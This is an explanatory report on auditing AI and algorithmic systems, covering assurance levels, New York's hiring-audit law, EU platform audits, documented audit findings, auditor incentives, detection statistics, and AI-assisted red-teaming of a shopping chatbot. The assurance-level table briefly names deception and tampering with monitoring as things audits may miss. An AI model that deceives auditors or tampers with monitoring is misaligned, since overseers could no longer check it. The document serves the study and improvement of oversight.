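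*Frontier AI Auditing* replaces the two degrees with four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) for companies that develop the most capable models:

| Level | Time and access | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to one system and a few internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; some access to the system's internals, company records and staff | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
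| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and decisions | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, its authors considered the two highest levels not yet feasible. They loosely estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. They acknowledge that an AAL-1 engagement would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards. Some of them work for organisations that test AI models for developers.

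A level describes how much an auditor knows, not how good the system is. An auditor could have very high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

No retailer would pay these prices to check a tool that recommends shop staff, but its auditor can copy the last column of the table. An auditor who reran the tests and interviewed recruiters would probably notice if the retailer had reported only its best results, but might not notice if it had deleted applications before handing over the data. The report could therefore include the sentence "Our conclusions assume that the retailer gave us every application it received."

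### When evidence is missing

Auditors of company accounts have four kinds of opinion to choose from. Lam and colleagues point out that AI auditing has no widely adopted equivalent, so readers may not know what a "pass" means. The last column adapts the four opinions to the retailer:

| Opinion | Meaning in a financial audit | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, or "clean" | The accounts give a fair picture | The tool and the procedures meet every criterion |
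| Qualified | The accounts give a fair picture except for a specific error or gap | They meet every criterion except the two that concern applicants aged 50 or over |
| Adverse | The errors are so serious and widespread that the accounts mislead | The tool and the procedures fail most of the criteria |
| Disclaimer | The auditor could not obtain enough evidence and gives no opinion | The retailer withheld the test file and most other records |

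Missing records can leave an auditor unable to tell whether a criterion was met. Suppose one criterion requires recruiters to open at least 95% of applications themselves. The auditor samples 200 applications, of which 170 have complete records, and finds that recruiters opened 165 of those 170, or 97%. Depending on how many of the other 30 they opened, the share for the whole sample could be anywhere from 82.5% to 97.5%. The auditor can report the 97% for applications with complete records, but can't conclude that the retailer met the criterion.

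If a company refuses access without a good reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw an "adverse inference", meaning they count the refusal against the company. This makes sense for a criterion about openness or record-keeping, and the refusal also gives the auditor a reason to trust the company's other statements less. For a criterion about the tool's sensitivity, the auditor should instead withhold an opinion and tell readers why.

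An auditor who does this risks losing clients. Lam and colleagues warn of "opinion shopping", in which companies look for the auditor most likely to give them a favourable result. They say that little or nothing prevents auditors from making their audits as easy to pass as possible.

### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, sets out what an employer has to publish but doesn't require the auditor to give an opinion. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs in the city unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The auditor may not work for the employer or the tool's vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped develop the tool.

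The auditor has to calculate selection rates (or scoring rates) and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. Before using the tool, the employer must post these items on the jobs section of its website:

- the date of the audit and the date the employer began using the tool
- the source of the data and an explanation of it
- the number of applicants in each group, with their rates and impact ratios
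- the number of people whose sex, race or ethnicity was unknown

The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics it will assess.

Age is not one of the required categories. If the retailer hired in New York, it could publish everything on the list without revealing that its tool passes over suitable older applicants.

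Local Law 144 also doesn't require employers to take any specific action because of an audit's results, according to New York City's FAQ, although they must still obey anti-discrimination laws. In one of the city's invented examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish even that large a disparity and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144.

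The published ratio may not describe the employer's own applicants well. Several employers can share one audit if each contributes its data, even if they are hiring for different kinds of jobs. An employer that has never used the tool can rely entirely on data from others. A retailer's website could therefore show ratios that come mainly from people who applied to banks.

Cen and Alur also point out that the rules don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process. Suppose the retailer's tool recommends 200 of 500 men and 150 of 500 women, an impact ratio of 0.75. Recruiters then interview 100 of those men and 95 of those women, so the selection rates are 20% and 19%, and the ratio is 0.95. Both calculations are correct, but a reader who sees only the 0.95 won't learn that the tool recommended women less often.

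Some auditors check more than the law requires. Lam and colleagues use 14 criteria for these audits. Eight cover the disparity calculations, and six cover whether someone at the company is responsible for bias and has assessed the risks. None sets a minimum impact ratio. A company could apparently pass with a low ratio if it calculated and disclosed the figure properly, so a pass does not show that the tool treats groups equally.

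### What employers published

*Null Compliance* (2024) investigated how many employers had posted these documents. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

Students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. Posted documents could be hard to find, and the students often ran out of time after clicking through more than 15 pages.

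It would be wrong to conclude that 95% of the employers broke the law. The researchers introduced the term "null compliance" for a situation in which outsiders can't tell whether an employer without a published audit has violated the law or was never subject to it. They list seven possible explanations for finding nothing. The right-hand column applies the city's rules to each:

| Explanation | Has the employer complied? |
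|---|---|
| It uses no automated hiring tool | Yes |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Not if the law covers the tool |
| It decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if it is right |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Not if it is already using the tool |
| It had an audit but kept the results private | No |
| It sends candidates the notice by email or post | Yes, as far as the notice is concerned |
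| It put the documents somewhere obscure | Probably not, because the rules require a clear and conspicuous place |

Employers have a lot of freedom to decide that the law doesn't cover them. The law applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two companies can use identical software and have different duties. The retailer could argue that its recruiters treat the recommendation as one factor among several, and an outsider would have no way to check. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

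The published results were good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors had left out another 20% of ratios because the groups, most of them Indigenous, were too small. One employer had removed its report from its website before the study began. An archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

There may be few low ratios because most of the tools treated groups similarly, but interviews with auditors suggest that some unfavorable audits may also have gone unpublished. According to *Null Compliance*, auditors told Groves and colleagues in a companion study that many tools on the market, possibly most, fall below 0.8. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. These are impressions rather than counts, and people who sell audits may benefit if tools look risky. Still, even if the tools were fair, chance alone would push some small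 groups below 0.8, so nine low ratios out of 386 is fewer than one might expect unless the auditors had very large samples.

Employers also have a financial reason to hide bad results. Publishing a low ratio could give evidence to people who might sue, and a discrimination case could cost far more than the maximum fine of $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year.

The sample came mainly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates or offered many internships, so it provides little evidence about shops and restaurants. The students did not submit applications, so they could not have seen notices employers sent later. The search also took place only a few months after enforcement began.

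### Enforcement, and what changed in 2026

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mostly by responding to complaints. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told a city council committee that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources to make up for this, and had not received a significant number of complaints. The small number of complaints isn't reassuring, because rejected applicants seldom know whether software scored their applications, let alone whether the law covers that software.

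In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a report on the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 (report 2024-N-6). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems when they reviewed the same companies.

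These 17 are possible violations, and one company could account for several of them. But the gap is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook for the reviews or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations. When the state's auditors called the city's 311 hotline to test how it handled complaints about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department.

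The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, ask employers to demonstrate their tools. A demonstration could help with null compliance, because an inspector could see how much weight recruiters give to a score. In August 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) still said that tighter enforcement would follow if the department acted on the recommendations.

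Local Law 144 still requires an audit. New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring, but doesn't amend the earlier law.

Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and has required them to tell employees when they use it. The state postponed the detailed rules in June. A Connecticut law will require notices from October 2027 but no audits. Cunningham and Witt note that courts there may consider an employer's anti-bias tests when someone sues for discrimination. That gives employers a reason to run tests and keep the results, though not necessarily to publish them.

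### Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

New York's law gives readers numbers without a verdict. The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, requires the largest online platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor every year to decide whether the company has met each obligation. Lam and colleagues list the possible outcomes as positive, positive with comments, and negative. The auditor's evidence must be relevant, sufficient and reliable, but the EU sets no numerical thresholds.

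Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, examined four of the first published reports. The accounting firm EY had audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and its competitor KPMG had audited TikTok. The audits covered August 2023 to June 2024. The researchers compared how the auditors had checked three obligations that depend on algorithms:

| Obligation | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
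|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the setting existed and was easy to reach | Could not obtain enough evidence for the whole period |
| Show minors no advertising based on profiling | Reported that the platform distinguished minors from adults, without giving a method or error rate | Accepted the age that users had stated; Meta showed no advertisements to users it identified as minors | Gave no opinion on the general duty to protect minors, because of a European Commission investigation |
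| Allow no advertising that targets people using sensitive data, such as their health | Found that advertisers could not select such categories | Noted who was responsible for the data under the contract | Tested whether the system blocked banned keywords |

Most of these methods could not show how the algorithms behaved. Finding a setting in a menu, for example, doesn't show that it changes anything. The comparison on YouTube came closest to a real test, although the auditors didn't report how much the recommendations changed. The keyword test on TikTok could show that a filter blocked certain words, but not whether advertisers reached the same people through harmless-looking interests, for example by targeting users who watch videos about living with diabetes.

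Auditors can't simply rely on a platform's own account of its algorithm either. Solarova and colleagues cite earlier research on the reasons TikTok gives users for its recommendations. TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never posted a comment.

KPMG was more open than EY about what it could not establish, and it reached less favourable conclusions. Solarova and colleagues worry that auditors are interpreting confidence inconsistently, so that a platform gets a positive result when its auditor makes a vague claim and a negative one when its auditor honestly reports missing evidence. Four reports can't prove this, and KPMG audited only one of the platforms, TikTok, so the difference could come from the auditor, TikTok's records or TikTok's legal situation. But EY's YouTube report gives no error rate that readers could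 use to check its claim about minors.

The researchers saw only the public versions of the audit reports. Confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests, and the auditors may not have done everything they reported. The study is therefore better evidence of how little outsiders can check than of how well EY and KPMG did their work.

Solarova and colleagues want auditors to add behavioural tests with simulated users, a method they work on themselves. They acknowledge that scripted accounts don't behave like real people and that other researchers have struggled to reproduce such tests. In their example, the auditor creates accounts with the same interests for simulated users aged 14 to 17 and 18 to 25. The auditor runs the accounts for up to an hour a day for 20 days and counts the advertisements that match their interests. If the minors' accounts don't receive significantly fewer of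 these advertisements than the adults' accounts, the researchers would conclude that the platform profiles minors.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence. If the auditor creates only a few accounts, even a large difference may not be statistically significant, so a small test could wrongly find that a platform profiles minors. An advertisement can also match a user's interests without any profiling, if the advertiser paid to appear beside gaming videos.

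The auditor could instead give two groups of teenage accounts different viewing histories, then show both groups the same videos. If the advertisements still matched each group's earlier viewing, the auditor could write, "In our test, the advertisements that teenage accounts saw depended on what they had watched before." To extend that statement to all minors on the platform, the auditor would need to show that the simulated accounts resembled real ones.

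## Whether audits find real problems

Careful auditors can still miss faults. To measure how well an audit works, a researcher would have to know how many faults the system has, how many the auditor finds, how many of the reported problems aren't real, and what the organisation repairs afterwards.

Suppose a researcher hides 20 faults in a copy of the retailer's tool and hires an auditor who doesn't know about them. The auditor reports 12 of the hidden faults and three problems that don't exist. The detection rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and three of the 15 findings, or 20%, are false alarms. If the retailer repairs nine of the 12 faults within a year, the audit has removed at most 45% of the original 20.

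Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on a complete ethics-based audit, and the auditors Schiff and colleagues interviewed rarely measured their own success. The evidence comes from individual audits that found faults, experiments on parts of the process, and a large trial of pollution auditors in India.

### Faults that audits have found

For *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They collected pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled each face by gender and skin type, and submitted the pictures to the programs. The test required only black-box access. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of the darker-skinned women.

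The US standards agency, NIST, regularly tested face recognition software but did not measure demographic differences before *Gender Shades*. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Outsider Oversight* that NIST therefore overlooked for years that some programs were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on newer versions of the three programs and added two companies that the first audit had not named. These were the error rates for darker-skinned women:

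| Company | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three named companies had all improved, and two of them now did far better than the newcomers, Amazon and Kairos. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that public criticism prompted the repairs. Nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored in the first audit, so they may have been improving too. The named companies also knew what kind of photographs the testers used and could have concentrated on those.

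Audits of DUO, the Dutch student-grant agency, found a bias that was not visible in the list of inputs to its risk score. Until 2023, DUO used the score to decide which students to check for falsely claiming the higher grant for people who live away from their parents. The score used a student's type of education, age and distance from the parents' home, but not ethnic origin. The accounting firm PwC and the foundation Algorithm Audit both found that students with a migration background were more likely to be checked. Algorithm Audit had to use figures from the national statistics office, because DUO didn't record students' origins. The government apologised in 2024 and later set aside €61 million to compensate students.

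Sometimes only a court can get auditors the access they need. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes a face recognition system in Buenos Aires that the city could legally use only to find fugitives. Civil-society groups sued, and technical experts appointed in the case found that the city had searched for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list of fugitives. A court declared the system unconstitutional.

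### Nine Dutch government algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) mainly examined whether organisations had their algorithms under control, whereas the cases above concern what systems did to people. The court checked each algorithm against a framework covering governance, data and models, privacy, IT management and ethics. Three of the nine met all the basic requirements. One matches traffic fines to addresses, one helps check welfare payments, and one helps assess whether people are medically fit to drive.

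The other six failed on one or more important points. The court gave the details in its full report in Dutch, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022):

| Requirement | Finding | State of the records |
|---|---|---|
| Control over access and changes | Inadequate at six of nine organisations | They could not show that only the right staff could open the data or change the algorithm |
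| Agreements with suppliers | Inadequate at both organisations that had outsourced their algorithm | The contract for a passport-photo checker had no clear terms about the algorithm |
| Checks for bias | Missing in most cases | The organisations often lacked the expertise to run such checks |
| Data protection assessment | Missing at two of nine | The police and the identity-data agency had not written one |
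| Collecting no more data than necessary | The police failed | They had collected data on nationality without using it in their calculations |

Some organisations also didn't compare the data that went into an algorithm with the data that came out. Because the software had reported no errors, they assumed that no records had gone missing.

These are real weaknesses, but the court did not show that any of the six algorithms had treated people wrongly. Most organisations had not tested for bias, so the court could not rule it out. The identity-data agency, for example, had no way to verify that its software judged passport photos correctly. To find out whether the software discriminated, an auditor would have had to submit photographs of people from different groups, as Buolamwini and Gebru did.

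The failure rate of six out of nine doesn't apply to government algorithms in general either. The court chose algorithms with a large impact and a high risk of misuse, and warned against generalising. It also considered only algorithms in current use, which excluded a notorious risk model that the benefits office had stopped using in July 2020. The data protection authority had found that the model's use of nationality was discriminatory.

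The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports that the state secretary for digitisation took immediate action in response, but that the court found the reactions of the police and the migration service particularly worrying.

### A fault that lasted for years

OxRec, a risk tool used by the Dutch probation service, shows how long a fault can go uncorrected. The service advises judges and prosecutors on how likely suspects and convicted offenders are to commit another crime. The service uses algorithms in about 44,000 cases a year, according to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026).

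In February 2026, the Dutch justice inspectorate reported that OxRec's formulas for suspects and convicted offenders had been swapped since 2018. The tool also didn't take proper account of drug use, ignored serious psychological problems and relied on old data about prisoners in Sweden. The inspectorate calculated that the swap had led to a wrong risk assessment in about a quarter of the recommendations (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering*, 2026), though DutchNews.nl gives the figure as 20%. In most cases the tool had made the risk look too low.

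Researchers had warned the justice ministry in 2020 that OxRec's use of postcodes could lead to indirect ethnic profiling. The service considered the warning and decided that there was enough scientific evidence for using information about neighbourhoods. The swapped formulas, which the warning did not cover, remained in use for more than five years after that. An auditor who thought to check the formulas could probably have discovered the swap by working out a few cases by hand and comparing the results with the tool's. That takes much less effort than a study of ethnic profiling.

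The service has since stopped using OxRec and intends to resume after correcting the faults. Its director could not rule out that some people had left prison too early or received longer sentences because of the tool, although she thought this very unlikely.

### A favourable result at pymetrics

Audits can also clear a company. In 2021, computer scientists led by Christo Wilson at Northeastern University published an audit of pymetrics, which screened job applicants by having them play computer games. Pymetrics said it tested its models under the four-fifths rule before employers used them. The researchers examined the source code and data and concluded that the company did what it claimed.

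The auditors called their work with pymetrics a "cooperative audit". Pymetrics paid for it and helped decide what they would investigate, and some of its employees co-wrote the paper. Raji and colleagues argue that letting the company help frame the questions compromised the audit's independence. The audit was also narrow in scope, since it could show that pymetrics applied the four-fifths rule correctly, but not that people who did well in the games would do well in the job.

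Wilson and his colleagues defended the arrangement on the grounds that it gave them access outsiders could not have obtained. They disclosed the funding and kept the right to publish what they found. These are good safeguards against hiding a bad result, but they don't answer the objection about scope, because a company that helps choose the questions can leave out the one it would fail, even if the auditors answer the rest honestly.

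Even so, the pymetrics audit went further than the one HireVue, another hiring company, commissioned from the audit firm ORCAA. Raji and colleagues report that ORCAA reviewed the documents for only one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. HireVue controlled the public release of the results and required people to sign a confidentiality agreement before reading the report.

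### Does it matter who pays the auditor?

Neither case proves that payment changed a finding. To prove that, researchers need to know the truth independently of the auditor and compare auditors who work under different arrangements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues did both in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), a study in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories have to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions.

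Factories chose and paid their own auditors. The average price of an audit was lower than the estimated cost of taking all the measurements, and some auditors were apparently not taking them. The system's formal rules were strict. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose their certificate for inaccurate reports.

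The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and included all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned half of the factories in each region to a new system with four changes:

- The factory had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned to it at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
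- Independent engineers returned unannounced to a random 20% of the sites to repeat the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Engineers also repeated measurements at a random sample of factories under the old system, giving the researchers a benchmark for both groups. Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low ones. Auditors under the new system were 23 percentage points less likely to make such a false report, a drop of about 80%.

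Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. The result held when Duflo and colleagues compared these auditors' reports under each system, so it was not simply due to better auditors joining the new one. About six months after the last audit, factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories had made the largest cuts. They had the most to lose because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

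The trial made all four changes together, so Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effect of payment from that of random assignment or repeat visits. Raji and colleagues cite the trial as evidence that audits are more accurate when a common fund pays for them, which it doesn't quite show. Duflo and colleagues also found some evidence that rewarding accuracy helped by itself, but it did not come from the randomised part of the study.

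Research on other industries suggests the same. Raji and colleagues describe studies in which car owners chose lenient inspectors and avoided emissions-testing stations that had failed their cars. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient with companies they had inspected before. The evidence for making companies change auditors regularly is more mixed, because an auditor who stays longer also gets to know the company better.

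The retailer's auditor has the same incentive, because an auditor who fails the tool may lose a customer. Even New York City's Local Law 144 lets employers choose and pay their auditors. An AI auditor also has more room for judgement than an engineer with a measuring device, and can favour the client without reporting false numbers by accepting a convenient threshold or a narrow scope.

But the size of the effect may not carry over. Gujarat's auditors worked in a market where everyone involved considered the reports unreliable, and Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. Factories cleaned up because they expected the regulator to act on accurate reports. A retailer that faces no penalty for a low impact ratio may not change how it hires, even if its auditor is honest.

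The repeat visits would be the easiest part to copy. A regulator could choose one in five hiring audits at random and have a second auditor run the same applications through the tool. This would catch invented or miscalculated figures, but not a criterion that was too easy to meet.

### How large must a fault be?

An honest auditor with good access can still fail to find a fault because the sample is too small. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) measured this in *Measurement Under Selection* for audits that look for patterns in a language model's errors. An auditor might check whether the model does worse on long questions, questions about tables, or dozens of other types. With so many comparisons, some will show a large difference by chance.

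Their procedure, called JANUS, is designed to filter out these accidents:

1. The auditor lists yes/no properties of the test questions in advance and splits the questions into two sets.
2. In the first set, the auditor calculates the model's error rate with and without each property. The difference is the gap.
3. The auditor shuffles the yes/no marks at random to create "decoys", which show how large a gap can arise by chance, and keeps only the properties whose gaps stand out.
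4. The auditor checks these on the second set. JANUS confirms a pattern if the same group again has more errors and the gap is at least 10 percentage points.

JANUS worked well on a very large fault. The researchers gave 160 questions about linked tables to the model Claude Haiku 4.5. Its error rate was 65% on questions that required several lookups in a row and 7.5% on the rest. JANUS confirmed this pattern and five others, four of which were variations on it.

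To find out what JANUS would miss, the researchers simulated audits in which exactly one property really affected the error rate. They repeated each simulation 10,000 times, using the sample sizes of their three real audits:

| Questions (first set + second set) | Properties tested | Confirmed, 5-point gap | Confirmed, 10-point gap | Confirmed, 15-point gap | Gap confirmed about 80% of the time |
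|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 + 80 | 10 | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 36–37 points |
| 75 + 75 | 7 | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% | 36–37 points |
| 55 + 60 | 41 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 46–47 points |

The retailer's tool has a 15-point gap between the youngest and oldest suitable applicants. An auditor looking for patterns in a sample this size would confirm such a gap less than 10% of the time.

Suppose, for example, that 40 of the 80 questions in the first set have a property, and the model's true error rate is 50% for those and 40% for the rest. The standard error of the gap is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 40 + 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 40), or about 11 points, so a true gap of 10 points can easily be measured as zero or 20. If the auditor also tests ten properties unrelated to the errors, the largest of those ten gaps will typically be about 20 points. The auditor will therefore have trouble telling the real pattern from the accidental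 ones, and even if the real pattern is picked out, it has to pass again in the second set.

An auditor who names one property in advance has a much easier task. With all 160 questions and no competing properties, a standard test would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 22 points. This is another reason for the retailer to set its criteria before the audit.

Larger samples also help. Repantis and colleagues give an approximate formula for the number of questions needed in the second set:

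*n* ≈ *z*² ÷ (*d* − *c*)² × [*q*(1 − *q*) ÷ *s* + *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *s*)]

Here *q* and *p* are the error rates with and without the property, *d* is the true gap between them, *c* is the minimum gap the auditor will report, and *s* is the share of questions with the property. For an 80% chance of passing, *z* is 0.84. If the error rates are 55% with the property and 40% without it, the minimum gap is 10 points, and half of the questions have the property, the second set needs about 276 questions. If only a fifth have it, the set needs about 436. The first set needs even more questions.

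No sample is large enough to reliably flag a true gap below the auditor's minimum. If the minimum is 10 points, a true gap of exactly 10 passes the second check only about half the time, and a smaller gap almost never passes in a very large sample.

To count false alarms, the researchers also shuffled the errors so that no real pattern remained, then ran JANUS 50,000 times for each audit. It confirmed at least one false pattern in 3.3%, 2.6% and 8.5% of runs for the three audits. The 8.5% was for the audit with 41 properties, and using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 cut it by more than half. A standard correction for multiple comparisons, followed by the same second check, produced false patterns in about 1.5% of runs.

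JANUS confirmed no systematic faults in two audits based on public tests. A search program had found groups of questions in these tests with error rates of up to 93%, which an auditor could easily have reported as faults. In an additional analysis, the gap for one property that had looked important fell from 36 points in the first set to 5 in the second. The researchers don't conclude that the model had no systematic faults, because the audits were too small to rule out moderate ones.

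The simulations tested one procedure, with a single real pattern and properties that each applied to half the questions. Rare properties would be harder to detect. The 80% figure therefore does not apply to audits in general, but the simulations do show that finding no pattern in only 160 examples is very weak evidence that none exists.

### Do AI assistants help?

Auditors can use AI to try more cases. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 university students to find failures in a shopping chatbot, such as unsafe advice about a product. Most had never done this kind of work. Each student spent 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with AI assistants that suggested prompts, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. About half of the students used the assistants first.

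Working alone, the students produced a failure in 11 of 248 attempts (4.4%). With the assistants, they did so in 51 of 310 (16.5%) and tried a wider range of tactics. Even the prompts they wrote themselves during the assisted session succeeded more often (12.9%), perhaps because they had picked up ideas from the suggestions. But 35 of the 71 students found no failures in either session, so a retailer that asked one inexperienced person to test its chatbot could easily get a clean result by luck.

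The assistants were less useful for judging what the students found. The AI detector flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 attempts, although only 51 attempts counted as successful. Some of the other 224 flagged attempts may have contained a different failure from the one the student was looking for, but several students complained that the detector raised too many alarms. Students still mostly accepted its judgments. Their description of the type of failure matched the detector's in 96% of the flagged cases, and they submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged.

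These figures measure successes per attempt. Nobody knew how many faults the chatbot had, so the share that the students found is unknown. The assistants may have helped the students find more faults or just trigger the same ones more often. As with AI-generated labels, auditors should record their own judgement first, and they should test the detector on conversations that people have already checked.

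### What happens after an audit

Checking whether an organisation has repaired a fault requires testing the system again. The four people Park and colleagues interviewed, who evaluate AI for online shops, wanted to be able to repeat a successful attack after a repair. The auditor has to keep the exact prompts and note the version of the system, because a summary such as "the chatbot gave unsafe advice" isn't enough to repeat the attack.

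Few published audits include a second test. Galdon Clavell's company, Eticas, examined a Brazilian program called Robot Laura that warns hospitals when a patient is getting worse. Using 2,874 hospital records, the auditors found that among patients aged 18 to 39, 67.9% of the warnings for men were correct, but only 39.3% of those for women. Eticas recommended telling hospital staff about the difference and recalibrating the program. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe these recommendations but not whether the hospitals or the developer followed them.

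A development team's willingness to cooperate is not always enough to make an audit effective. Eticas also carried out 13 smaller assessments of AI projects in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, and the development teams willingly shared their documents, data and code. But a team that followed every recommendation got no certificate, no better access to funding and no advantage in public contracts. Kun (2025) argues in *Can AI be Accountable?* that accountability requires some form of sanction. The evidence from Gujarat supports this for polluting factories, but the makers of face recognition software seem to have responded to bad publicity alone.

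### Why published audits give no detection rate

The share of published audits that found faults may differ from the share among all audits, because many are never published. *Can AI be Auditable?* notes that companies rarely share the results of internal audits with outsiders. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe three full audits from their own practice, and the clients released only the one on Robot Laura.

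One of the unreleased audits, delivered in March 2020, examined a model that a Latin American government used to identify children at risk. The model scored 3.9 million children. Its developers advertised 0.94 on a measure of how well it ranked children, where 1 is perfect. But at the threshold the government used, the model missed about one in four of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although the developers had left them out of training and testing.

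The auditors found that the model was predicting separation rather than harm, because separation was easiest to predict. It also missed children whom the authorities had never noticed. Six years later, the auditors don't know whether the government corrected any of these problems. Before 2026, a count of published audits would not have included this case.

Selective publication can make faults look rarer or more common than they are. Suppose auditors examine 100 tools and find serious faults in 40 of them, a true share of 40%. If employers publish all 60 clean results but only 10 of the bad ones, faults appear in 14% of the published audits. If the auditors are academics who publish 36 of the bad results but only six of the clean ones, faults appear in 86%.

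Auditors also don't choose systems at random. The Dutch court looked for high-risk algorithms, and journalists and researchers usually start with a suspicion. Other systems go unaudited because nobody pays for an audit or gives auditors access. Amnesty International, for example, tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana but could not get access. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count fewer than 20 published audits and assessments in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, while Latin American governments alone have used at least 234 algorithms. They have an interest in the demand for audits, and their count depends on how they define an audit, but even a count several times higher would leave most systems unexamined.

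Even a complete and random set of audits would show only how often auditors find something. Calculating a detection rate also requires knowing how many faults they missed. In Gujarat, the second measurement showed what each reading should have been. Nobody has an equivalent check for a hiring tool, where the faults could range from a wrong label to a confusing form.

Two auditors can estimate the total number of real faults by examining the same tool independently. Suppose one finds 12 real faults at the retailer, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The first auditor found six of the second auditor's 10 faults, or 60%. If that rate applies to all faults, the tool has about 12 ÷ 0.6, or 20. Together the auditors found 16, so about four remain undiscovered.

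Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. It works only if a fault found by one auditor is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. In practice, both auditors tend to notice the obvious faults and overlook the obscure ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. If two auditors had examined OxRec only for ethnic profiling, their lists might have matched, but both would have missed the swapped formulas.
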